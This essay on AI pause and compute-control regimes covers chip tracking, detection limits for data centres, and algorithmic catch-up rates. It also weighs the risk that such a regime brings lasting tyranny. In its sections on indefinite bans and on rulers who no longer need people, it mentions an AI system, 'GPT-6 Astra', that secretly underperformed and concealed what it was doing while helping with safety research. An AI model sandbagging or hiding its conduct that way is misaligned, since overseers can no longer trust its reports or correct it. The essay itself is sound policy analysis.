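**Chip manufacture** is the easiest place to intervene. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors from a national regulator or an international agency could count the chips at each plant and follow them through packaging to a data centre, while export officials watched sales of chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today to control new chips, because governments could halt production if all else failed.

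Barnett and colleagues consider a moratorium on new AI chips. Rival states could verify compliance without inspecting what anyone computes. Ordinary firms would pay more and wait longer for AI hardware, while private citizens would notice little beyond a change in the price of AI services.

**Chip location** is harder to control, because companies have already bought millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites. Under MIRI's treaty, police and intelligence agencies would search for the rest through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

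A university lab or start-up with more than 16 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site or rent computing time instead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes pushing small buyers towards renting now and making new chips stop working unless their location can be verified. Households would notice no change if the rules exempted home computers and gaming cards, as Barnett and colleagues hope they would.

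**Data centres** would have inspectors on site, with continuous physical access to the chips at first, backed by tamper-proof cameras and by meters on the power supply and network. The inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were being used for training or for inference, which is the running of a finished model. Inference on existing models would stay legal, so someone using a chatbot shouldn't notice any change. A company renting a large block of computing time would probably have to prove its identity, much as a new bank customer does.

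**Training runs** of medium size would need permission from a licensing authority. Inspectors could repeat parts of the declared calculation to check that the developer had run what it said and used only approved methods. Few ordinary firms would need to apply. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the amount of computation at which MIRI's treaty requires approval. However, developers may learn to spread one large run over many small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers might then look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, which could mean monitoring the traffic of people who have nothing to do with AI.

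Controlling **research on algorithms** would require much closer state oversight of individuals. MIRI's treaty would outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines the monitoring, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Officials would interview them, and intelligence agencies would look for secret programmes. Barnett and colleagues list measures as intrusive as monitoring researchers' computers.

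Most people would never meet an inspector, but a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary software firm might need legal advice before testing an idea. Restrictions could also affect what people are allowed to read. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new training algorithms if training becomes very cheap, and enforcing those limits as they enforce bans on illegal pornography.

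**Copies of existing models** are the hardest input to control. A model is a file, about a terabyte for the best open ones, and developers make many copies of it during training. A company could erase every copy and still be unable to prove it, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, including firms' own servers running AI, and check what people were using them for. MIRI therefore wants a halt to begin before anyone trains such a model.

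It may already be late for that. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful one. In August 2026 he still treated existing models as safe to run, but in November METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. That casts doubt on his assumption, at least for the models leading companies use internally.

### The smallest data centre that officials can find

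Inspectors cannot monitor a data centre they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be detected down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is actively hiding them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out in satellite images. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. In the test behind the estimate, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

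Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on that one analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but operators who tried to hide larger ones could make them harder to find.

Ten thousand chips is far more than the 16 that MIRI's treaty would allow. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 would take three days. Satellites could not enforce that ceiling, so the coalition would have to rely on owners declaring their existing chips and on tracking every new one from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect lower limits to weaken tracking much less than detection.

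Detection is more useful for a run on the scale of the 2026 frontier. The same 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a bigger site that satellites could see. Detection offers this protection only as long as training a dangerous model takes that much compute.

### How fast a small actor catches up

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with less compute each year. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Suppose that a leading developer pauses completely while a rival with a tenth of its compute carries on. The rival needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to draw level:

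time to catch up = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute)

The rival needs about 3.3 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 10), or 2.2 years. A rival with 1% of the leader's compute needs 6.6 halvings, or 4.4 years. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the first rival could need between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

Most newer estimates show faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from reasoning and other later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a yearly reduction of 16 or 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the trends are averaged. It forecast about 20 times for the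 following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Halving time | Rival with 10% of the leader's compute | Rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (Epoch's low end) | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8× (the 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10× (Epoch's best guess) | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20× (MIRI's forecast) | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
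| 60× (MIRI's highest average) | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

All of these rates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about 10 times a year by comparing individual models, but its results ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. He modelled whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without extra chips or human researchers, and it did so in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. If AI in a hidden laboratory could speed up its own development in this way, even the lower rows of the table could be too slow.

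The table also depends on the rival keeping up the historical pace alone and with few chips, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. A small actor would gain much less from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same pattern, in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing.

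Epoch finds this plausible but far from proven, partly because the evidence is extrapolated from small experiments to runs 100,000 times larger. It also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. This would help a rival that could still use the leader's models.

A pause would also cut off the flow of new ideas from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which a rival six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, fewer ideas reach the rival as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. But chips keep accumulating during the modeled pause, and a rival that obeyed the agreement for two years before secretly breaking it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. This is a reason to limit chip production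 during a pause as well as monitor how people use the chips.

### How long compute controls can last

Carlsmith guesses that by controlling compute, a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and perhaps longer, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. It could tighten its limits on compute as algorithms improved. He doubts that this would work for decades, because secret projects would need less and less compute, and the coalition would eventually have to stop AI research as well.

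Carlsmith thinks restricting research might be manageable within one country. Governments already ban some research on pathogens and chemical weapons, and serious enforcement deters most people. But each government would also need to know that its rivals had no secret programme. Research is harder to detect than a data centre, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed for high confidence "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than monitoring compute.

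Carlsmith's "few years" depends partly on the 8-month figure. A site at the detection limit of 10,000 chips has a tenth of the compute of a training run on 100,000. At that 2024 rate, it would match the run's results after 2.2 years, but at Epoch's best guess it would need only one year. Carlsmith's estimate could still be right because, as he notes, a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress. A rival that catches up has also only reached the point where the leader stopped, which is not yet dangerous if the leader stopped early enough.

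Tightening the limits won't help for long, though. A training run that takes 10,000 chips now would fit on 16 after about six years at the older rate, or less than three at the newer one. The coalition would then have to find training runs on hardware about the size of a cupboard.

MIRI wants research controls from the start for this reason. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research controls to restrain AI for more than a few months, a much shorter period than Carlsmith's. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but warn that without restrictions, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. In effect, they would monitor tens of thousands of specialists to avoid having to monitor the whole population.

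That trade makes sense only if a pause has to be long. Scher and colleagues think alignment may take decades, whereas Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research. If he is right, a regime needs to control only chips and data centres, the third of the six levels of state involvement, and to secure whatever agreement between states is needed to make the limits hold abroad. The longer plan requires powers over scientists that none of the first four levels includes. MIRI's own researchers see a danger in this plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of locking in something like a global authoritarian regime as medium under an internationally coordinated halt, although they rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low.

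### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of these plans often point to nuclear controls. PauseAI wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. The comparison is reassuring because nuclear inspectors have worked for decades without troubling ordinary people.

Uranium is unusually easy to police, however. In large quantities, its main uses are bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the fuel to the power station and stop there, because nobody can make a bomb out of electricity. AI chips, by contrast, are general-purpose. The same chip can train a dangerous model, search for a new drug or answer a customer's complaint, and only the calculation differs. On this view, officials can't police how people use chips without inspecting ordinary users' work, which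 would intrude on nearly every business and profession.

Supporters can reply that the regime doesn't need to understand all those uses. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for months, and few other jobs do. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic from outside the chips without reading anyone's data. Hardware could limit how fast chips exchange information, which would hamper large training runs. Developers could also prove cryptographically that a training run was the one they declared, without revealing its contents. If every check failed, inspectors could cut the power, which would reveal nothing about the users. Small users would fall below the threshold, and the customers of a large data centre could keep their data private.

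This is a good answer in principle, but much of the technology is missing. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring built into chips their lowest grade for readiness. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external measurements could cover every older chip that lacks built-in security. Until such tools work against a government determined to cheat, inspectors would need close physical access, and users would have to trust them not to inspect more than they should.

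Privacy-preserving checks also work much better for detecting a large training run than for determining what someone wants from a finished model. If a dangerous model were already in circulation, inspectors would have to pick out requests to design a pathogen or improve an AI system from millions of innocent ones. The regime could instead restrict chips to running models on an approved list. Officials would then not have to read the requests, but whoever controlled the list would decide which AI everyone may use.

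The comparison with uranium therefore works best for chip factories and large training runs. It fails for finished models, because people can copy a model but not enriched uranium. It also weakens over time, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability shrinks tenfold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

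## How could the regime itself become a catastrophe?

As training gets cheaper, a regime that wants to keep the same models out of reach has to watch more machines and more people. Some officials will abuse that power. Most abuse ends when a court, an election, a revolt or the next ruler stops it, so a safety regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it also removed the ways people have got rid of bad governments before. Critics have described several chains of events that could do this, though most would need much more than a licensing system to get started.

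### A world without rivals

Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter starts from the fact that the main totalitarian states did not last long. Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany, and other regimes softened after a leader died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

Caplan asks whether this was luck. In *What the Future Holds*, extracts he published on Econlib, he describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. Their system survives only if their successors believe in it. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they see there demoralises them. He concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the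 succession problem.

For a safety regime, the chain would run like this:

1. Governments decide that no country can handle AI alone, and unite to control it.
2. The union takes over its members' armies. Nobody outside is left to defeat it, or to show its officials a freer way of living.
3. A totalitarian movement captures the union, or its own leaders turn into one.
4. Technology settles the succession, and the regime stops changing.

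The fear that created the union could help with the third step. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger, which only great sacrifices under total control could overcome. No one has yet managed the fourth step. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions of state dollars on life extension research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead put an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, tell it to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and use error correction to stop those goals from drifting.

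This argument applies to worldwide policing (level 6 on the scale of state involvement) and to any moratorium whose enforcer absorbs the states under it. It doesn't apply to licensing or chip monitoring within one country, or to a treaty that sends inspectors abroad but lets its members keep their armies. The United States and China would lead MIRI's proposed coalition together but remain rivals. Caplan could answer that a coalition strong enough to coerce everyone else might merge over time, but he would need to support that extra assumption.

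The historical evidence for Caplan's argument is only modest, because there are so few cases. North Korea is an awkward case for it, since the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. Perhaps a government can shut out a rival's influence if it accepts poverty. In that case, rivals protect people less than Caplan thinks, and losing them would matter less too.

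Caplan also assumes that the original danger is exaggerated. On Econlib in 2008, he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for world government. Of all the threats in the book, including the one in his own chapter, only nuclear war worried him. He concludes that moderation and inaction are underrated, because countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved. That is good advice for problems that leave time to change course, but LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI is one of them.

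### A ban that never ends

At the 2023 debate that Ben West hosted, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause because she thought governments were unlikely ever to agree on an effective global one, and that if they did, the institutions enforcing it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. These two problems can't both occur, since a pause that nobody can enforce doesn't create a tyrant, but either one would be enough for her argument.

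For the second she relied on Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who works on treaties at MIRI). In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he put the chance of a long ban at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than 10 years compared with laissez-faire. A ban could meet this definition without lasting forever or being tyrannical, so the figure is not a probability of tyranny.

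Barnett knows that many moratoriums end quickly. In 1974 scientists adopted one on recombinant DNA research and soon lifted it. But in 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. He expects a moratorium on AI to become lasting by default, as Germany's did. The main fear is that a system will hide its intentions, and he doubts that anyone could prove otherwise within decades. Meanwhile computing power would accumulate, so capabilities might jump when the ban ended, and each extra year would make lifting it more frightening.

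The argument that a long ban would lead to a police state depends on computation getting cheaper. In 2023, 10²⁴ FLOP of computation, the ceiling in MIRI's treaty, cost about $1 million. Barnett thought that much computation might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their original level in 7 to 10 years. Any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich, and governments haven't managed to eliminate even tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. Barnett concluded, with some hesitation, that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a ban for more than a few decades. Some of the damage might outlast the police state, just as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after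 reunification.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* in September 2026, but with a faster fall in costs. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of 3 to 30. Regulators trying to control AI above a fixed level of power would therefore have to cover more firms and countries every year. They would find no clear line between AI and other software, and regulatory agencies tend to expand even without such pressure. Hanson sees a real risk that an AI agency would end up covering most computer hardware and software.

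He considers a narrower rule that would apply only to the most powerful systems of the day. If it held those systems back, more and more developers would catch up with them and fall under the rule. If it instead decided who could build them and how, it would soon have to bind many countries, which he thinks would in effect require a world government. Existing global regulators can do little more than scold or nudge. He adds that people learn to control things by working with examples of them, so a ban on powerful AI would hinder the research that might justify lifting the ban.

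Hanson's rate suggests that Barnett's "few decades" is probably too long. Epoch AI's best guess is also that the cost of training falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $10,000 after four years. A government that wanted to stop everyone from repeating that run would face Barnett's dilemma within a few years. The argument is strongest against a moratorium at level 4, which would have to grow into level 6 or fail. It also applies to licensing at level 2 if officials set a standard that nobody can meet. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, which is legal but has barely grown since 1990.

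Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk that AI development would never restart after a ban is low. She compares people who worry about this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people won't forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear that a ban would last out of habit, but a weaker one to Caplan, because people could remember what they were missing and still be unable to overrule the government that enforced the ban.

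A different reply is to design the regime so that it never freezes AI at one level. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours rules that stay in force at each new stage of development but give developers a realistic way to qualify for the next one. Officials would then have less need to police old capabilities as they start to run on smaller machines, though they would still have to stop anyone who skipped the tests. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that needs no enforcer, in which one company stops its frontier training and resumes if the others don't follow.

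Neither Barnett nor Hanson rules out a strong regime in every case. Hanson says a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies. Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the case for catastrophe was abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved, citing GPT-4's good conduct. The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance have weakened that objection, but they don't meet his condition because they don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

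### One project, or one army

A regime can concentrate power without anyone setting up a world government. Carlsmith is most concerned that many forms of international restraint would centralise AI development, especially if they allowed progress to continue. Inspectors can enforce a simple halt from outside, but to approve new models, officials from several countries would have to evaluate the most advanced systems. He doubts that they could easily do so without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Once member countries had shared these, they would have fewer reasons to keep separate projects. The directors of a merged project would control the best AI in the world and have legal authority to stop anyone from matching it. If they turned against the governments that appointed them, nobody would have comparable systems to resist with.

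Enforcement by one dominant country carries much the same risk. Carlsmith describes a spectrum from restraint imposed by a single country to restraint that every country accepts voluntarily. Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente" lies somewhere between, with a coalition of democracies using rewards and pressure to bring others in. At the coercive end, the enforcer needs a military lead that nobody can challenge, and it may well use advanced AI to keep that lead. A successful coup in that country could then put the whole world under a dictator.

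Even a merger among allies would remove some checks. *Should there be just one western AGI project* says that combining the West's efforts to build AI that matches people in every area would leave no other Western project, give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, and tie the developers more closely to the US government. How much this matters depends on whether a single project could make good use of markets and of checks and balances, and on how much power would concentrate even with several projects.

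These objections apply mainly to level 5, and to level 4 when one military does the enforcing. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, raises a related worry about lower levels. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he warns that restricting access to models could leave them to groups rich enough to train their own or unscrupulous enough to steal them. He thinks such groups could become more powerful than any state.

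A plain moratorium avoids the first of Carlsmith's problems, because nobody would have the superior system, but it doesn't avoid the second if only one country can enforce the moratorium. He also warns that unwise restraint could give authoritarian regimes an advantage, and some people will see that as a reason to merge the democracies' projects. Howard's fear about licensing depends on how many developers get a licence. Training costs already keep the number of developers small, and a licence at least lets outsiders examine their work.

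### When rulers no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls the East German border guards who refused to shoot their fellow citizens in 1989. He also describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose equipment showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false and broke protocol by not reporting it.

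Patel expects AI to do 99% of the work in the military, government and business within 20 years. If he is right, a ruler could replace soldiers, police and clerks with systems that don't refuse orders. A general could no longer threaten to defect with his troops, and striking officials could no longer bring a ministry to a halt. Solving the technical problem of alignment would make this worse, since success could produce an army of perfectly obedient AI systems.

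AI also removes a limit on surveillance. Governments already collect more video and messages than their staff can examine. Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI examine the footage from every security camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which AI companies charge for data) and a price of $0.10 per million tokens:

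100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames a year × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion a year

His figure of about $30 billion follows from his assumptions. He also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. The table applies Hanson's full range to the same sum.

| Years after the estimate | Price falls 3× a year | Price falls 10× a year | Price falls 30× a year |
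|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 2 | $3.5 billion | $315 million | $35 million |
| 4 | $390 million | $3 million | $39,000 |

The smallest numbers are too low to be a realistic total budget, because they cover only the cost of feeding images into a model. They leave out the cost of getting access to privately owned cameras, moving and storing the video, and sending someone to act on what the AI finds, none of which will fall tenfold a year. Analyzing one frame every ten seconds would also miss a good deal, and analyzing one every second would cost ten times as much. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, a rich government could soon afford the analysis, and law and custom would then have to provide the protection that cost used to provide.

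This chain can begin at any level of state involvement, including none, because a government can buy AI soldiers and cheap surveillance without any safety regime. A regime would make matters worse if it gave the state the best models, as at level 5, or a standing reason to watch everyone, as at level 6. Patel fears that a would-be despot could stretch the vague terms of even ordinary AI regulation to forbid models that refuse government orders. Strict chip limits could instead delay the AI army, if they also bound the government.

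Patel hopes that AI systems will have a robust sense of right and wrong and will sometimes refuse, as the border guards did. He admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and Astra's behaviour illustrates the problem. People would welcome ethical doubts in a torturer's assistant, but Astra was helping with safety research and concealed what it was doing. An AI that refuses openly would be a better safeguard against tyrants than one that acts in secret, and much easier to correct when its moral judgement is mistaken.

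### Could a world government raise the total risk?

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok leaves aside freedom and happiness and argues that Bostrom's surveillance state would fail even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. The state would have to stay in power to do its job. He thinks at least 15% of humanity would probably resent and resist it, so killing them could amount to the devastation that Bostrom wanted to prevent. The state would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create new elites. Europe's feudal landholders lost influence when merchants and manufacturers grew rich.

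A world government might create dangerous technologies of its own. It would want nuclear weapons and the most advanced military AI to suppress every other armed group. To watch everyone, it would need an AI system that saw and heard nearly everything people did and could send armed officers after them. This would give the AI enormous access, which is one of the three conditions for losing control of it.

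Tabarrok's main doubt is that a government with the power to reduce risk would use it for that purpose. Most countries subsidise farming, though economists have long considered this wasteful, because small, organised groups benefit while everyone else pays only a little. A world government could spread the costs over even more people, and would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

This last point is his strongest, and it doesn't depend on anyone being a tyrant. The claim about killing is weaker, because plenty of governments survive widespread resentment without massacres, and the 15% is a guess. His target is also an extreme version of level 6, which Bostrom stopped short of recommending. Tabarrok accepts that some global governance can bring big advantages. Applied to chip monitoring or a treaty between states, his argument only warns that organised interests may capture the regulators.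 That could make a regime useless or corrupt, but making it permanent would take much more.

### Leaving AI alone also concentrates power

These objections have to be weighed against what would happen without a regime, because power would shift then too. 80,000 Hours warns that a state that got far enough ahead in AI might be able to dominate the rest by conquest or by threats alone. It wouldn't need a treaty or a world government to do so. Companies could gather power in the same way. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects to letting an industry-controlled body set safety standards, because companies that profit from AI would be deciding how much risk everyone else has to accept. Without any regulation, each company makes that decision on its own.

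Howard's answer is to spread the technology through open-source models, which anyone can download. That would weaken a corporate monopoly, but Patel points out that it wouldn't prevent surveillance. If every leading company refused to help a government analyse its camera footage, officials could wait a year or so and use an open model that was good enough. Patel doubts that citizens could use AI to check the government as effectively as the government could use it to watch them, because AI strengthens whatever power people already have and the state starts with a monopoly on violence.

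Whether a race would concentrate power more than a regime depends largely on how long a lead lasts. A smaller rival can catch up if the leader stops, but if the leader keeps going, the gap may persist. If the leader's AI also speeds up the leader's research, the gap may grow until nobody can close it. A moratorium binding every major power would prevent anyone from winning this way. A single project would deliberately create a winner, in the hope that it would be responsible. The fear of tyranny is therefore a strong objection to level 5, but it can support limits that apply equally to the United States and China.

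### Why estimates of lasting tyranny differ so much

Few people have put numbers on these dangers, and the numbers they have given are very far apart.

| Estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, overall | A world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan, if the number of countries does not fall | The same | 0.1% |
| Caplan, if the number of countries falls to one | The same | 25% |
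| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | AI gives someone a decisive edge (10%), a totalitarian state has it (3%) and entrenches itself perpetually (1%) | 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, revised version | Technology makes entrenchment possible (25%), someone tries it (25%) and succeeds (5%) | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

Caplan's overall figure is about 1,700 times the earlier one from 80,000 Hours, partly because the revised calculation looks about a century ahead, while Caplan allows ten centuries for the regime to appear. Spread evenly, his 5% is roughly 0.5% per century, so the longer period accounts for a factor of ten at most. The estimates also differ in how long the regime must last. Caplan would count a regime that collapsed after 1,500 years, even though it would not be perpetual.

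The estimates also differ because their methods do. Caplan made a single guess covering every route to world tyranny. The earlier calculation followed one route, in which a totalitarian state gets decisive AI, and multiplied three small probabilities. Multiplying makes the result look more precise than it is, because modest changes at each step have a large effect on it. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* says the organisation updated the article after feedback. The new inputs, none of them extreme, raised the estimated risk about a hundredfold and brought it close to Caplan's rate per century.

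None of these overall figures measures how much risk a safety regime would add, but Caplan's conditional estimates come closer. In his judgement, the danger is 250 times greater if the world ends up with one country than if the number of countries doesn't fall. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply a 20% chance of unification, so his overall figure depends largely on how likely he thinks countries are to merge. The comparison still overstates the danger of a voluntary union, because it includes cases where a totalitarian state unites the world by conquest.

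The revised estimate also depends on the number of countries. 80,000 Hours gives a would-be eternal dictator only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. That expectation still makes sense under a treaty between armed states, but a world government would leave no other countries to resist, so the 5% would have to go up.

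## How can the two dangers be compared?

A one-in-330 chance of lasting tyranny could be a decisive or trivial objection to a strong regime, depending on how much AI risk the regime would remove, how much risk of tyranny would exist without the regime, and how bad each outcome would be. People arguing about state power over AI often mention only one of these factors. Putting them all into one formula shows what two people disagree about, though it can't settle the argument.

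### Expected loss

Let p be the probability that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, and q the probability of lasting tyranny if it doesn't. A and T measure how bad the two outcomes are. C is the ordinary cost of the regime, such as slower medical research and the abuses that courts or elections later correct. The expected loss adds up the possible losses, each weighted by its probability:

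expected loss = pA + (1 − p)qT + C

The formula includes the factor (1 − p) because it counts tyranny only in futures that escape an AI catastrophe. Oddly, this means a regime whose only effect was to prevent AI catastrophes would make tyranny slightly more likely, because more futures would contain people who could be oppressed.

In a purely illustrative example, A is 1 and C is 0. Without a regime, the AI risk p is 10% and the risk of tyranny q is 3%. A strong regime halves p to 5% but doubles q to 6%.

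| Badness of tyranny | Expected loss without the regime | Expected loss with the regime |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (as bad as an AI catastrophe) | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.127 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 × 1 = 0.107 |
| T = 3 (three times as bad) | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 × 3 = 0.181 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 × 3 = 0.221 |

The regime is worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, and a mistake if tyranny is three times worse. It breaks even at a T of about 1.67. Two people who agree on every probability here could therefore still disagree about the regime if they differ on how bad tyranny is relative to the other outcome.

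Now suppose tyranny is more likely without the regime, because a company or state might win an AI race and dominate everyone else. If q is 8% without the regime and still 6% with it, the regime reduces both dangers. Its expected loss is then lower however bad tyranny is, so even someone who considers tyranny a hundred times worse than extinction should support it.

The break-even point moves a long way when the probabilities change.

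| AI risk (p), without → with the regime | Tyranny risk (q), without → with the regime | The regime does more harm than good if T is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 5% | 3% → 6% | 1.67 |
| 10% → 5% | 3% → 4% | 4.5 |
| 10% → 8% | 3% → 6% | 0.71 |
| 50% → 25% | 3% → 6% | 8.3 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 3% → 6% | 0.17 |
| 10% → 5% | 0.1% → 25% | 0.21 |
| 10% → 5% | 8% → 6% | no value of T |

The row that ends at 25% uses Caplan's guesses for a world with its present number of countries and for one united under a single government. With those figures, halving a 10% AI risk would not justify a world government even if tyranny were only a quarter as bad as extinction. The row with a 1% AI risk shows why people who think AI is fairly safe find strong regimes so unattractive. Halving a small risk does very little good, while the regime can still add considerable danger.

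Most of the public dispute is therefore about probabilities. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about p. Belrose's objection to a pause is largely about how much its enforcers would raise q, and people who fear a race for dominance think q is already high. Better evidence about AI systems and governments could, in principle, resolve these disagreements, but it could not fully resolve one about T, which depends on what makes a future worth having.

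### Is tyranny worse than extinction?

People argued about this during the Cold War, under the slogan "better red than dead". In a passage from his autobiography reproduced on *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Bertrand Russell recalled discussing nuclear weapons on television with Eleanor Roosevelt. She said she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to communism. Russell was horrified and thought he must have misheard, until he read her remarks in the next day's papers.

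The best argument for Roosevelt's ranking is that extinction would end human suffering, while a tyranny could keep billions of people in misery for generations. A ruler with advanced AI might be able to make that misery worse than any in history. If most of those lives were worse than no life at all, each further generation would add to the harm.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher McMahan (1986) argued for the opposite ranking. He concluded that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination for three groups. Most people in the West would die in a war, whereas most people already living under Soviet rule found their lives worth living. Neutral countries would probably face mass death, or chaos that produced governments just as repressive, and future generations might never exist.

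He also answered people who would rather die than live under the Soviets. He argued that under Soviet domination they could still choose death and others could choose to live, whereas nuclear destruction would leave nobody a choice. Even someone who valued liberty above everything therefore had a reason to prefer domination.

From this McMahan derived a rule much like the formula with T below 1. A policy that makes the worse disaster less likely is better, even if it makes the lesser one more likely, as long as the increase isn't significantly larger than the decrease and there are no other serious side effects. He used this rule to argue that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue its existing policy of deterrence. He left open whether a third policy, such as keeping a minimal arsenal, might be better than either. He conceded that the argument would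 be weaker if the risk of nuclear war were already very low, because little risk would be left to reduce.

McMahan's reasoning only partly applies to AI. He judged Soviet rule by how people actually lived in Poland and elsewhere, and a milder tyranny of that kind would leave most lives worth living. But a regime with total surveillance might be able to prevent suicide, which would take away the choice his argument relied on.

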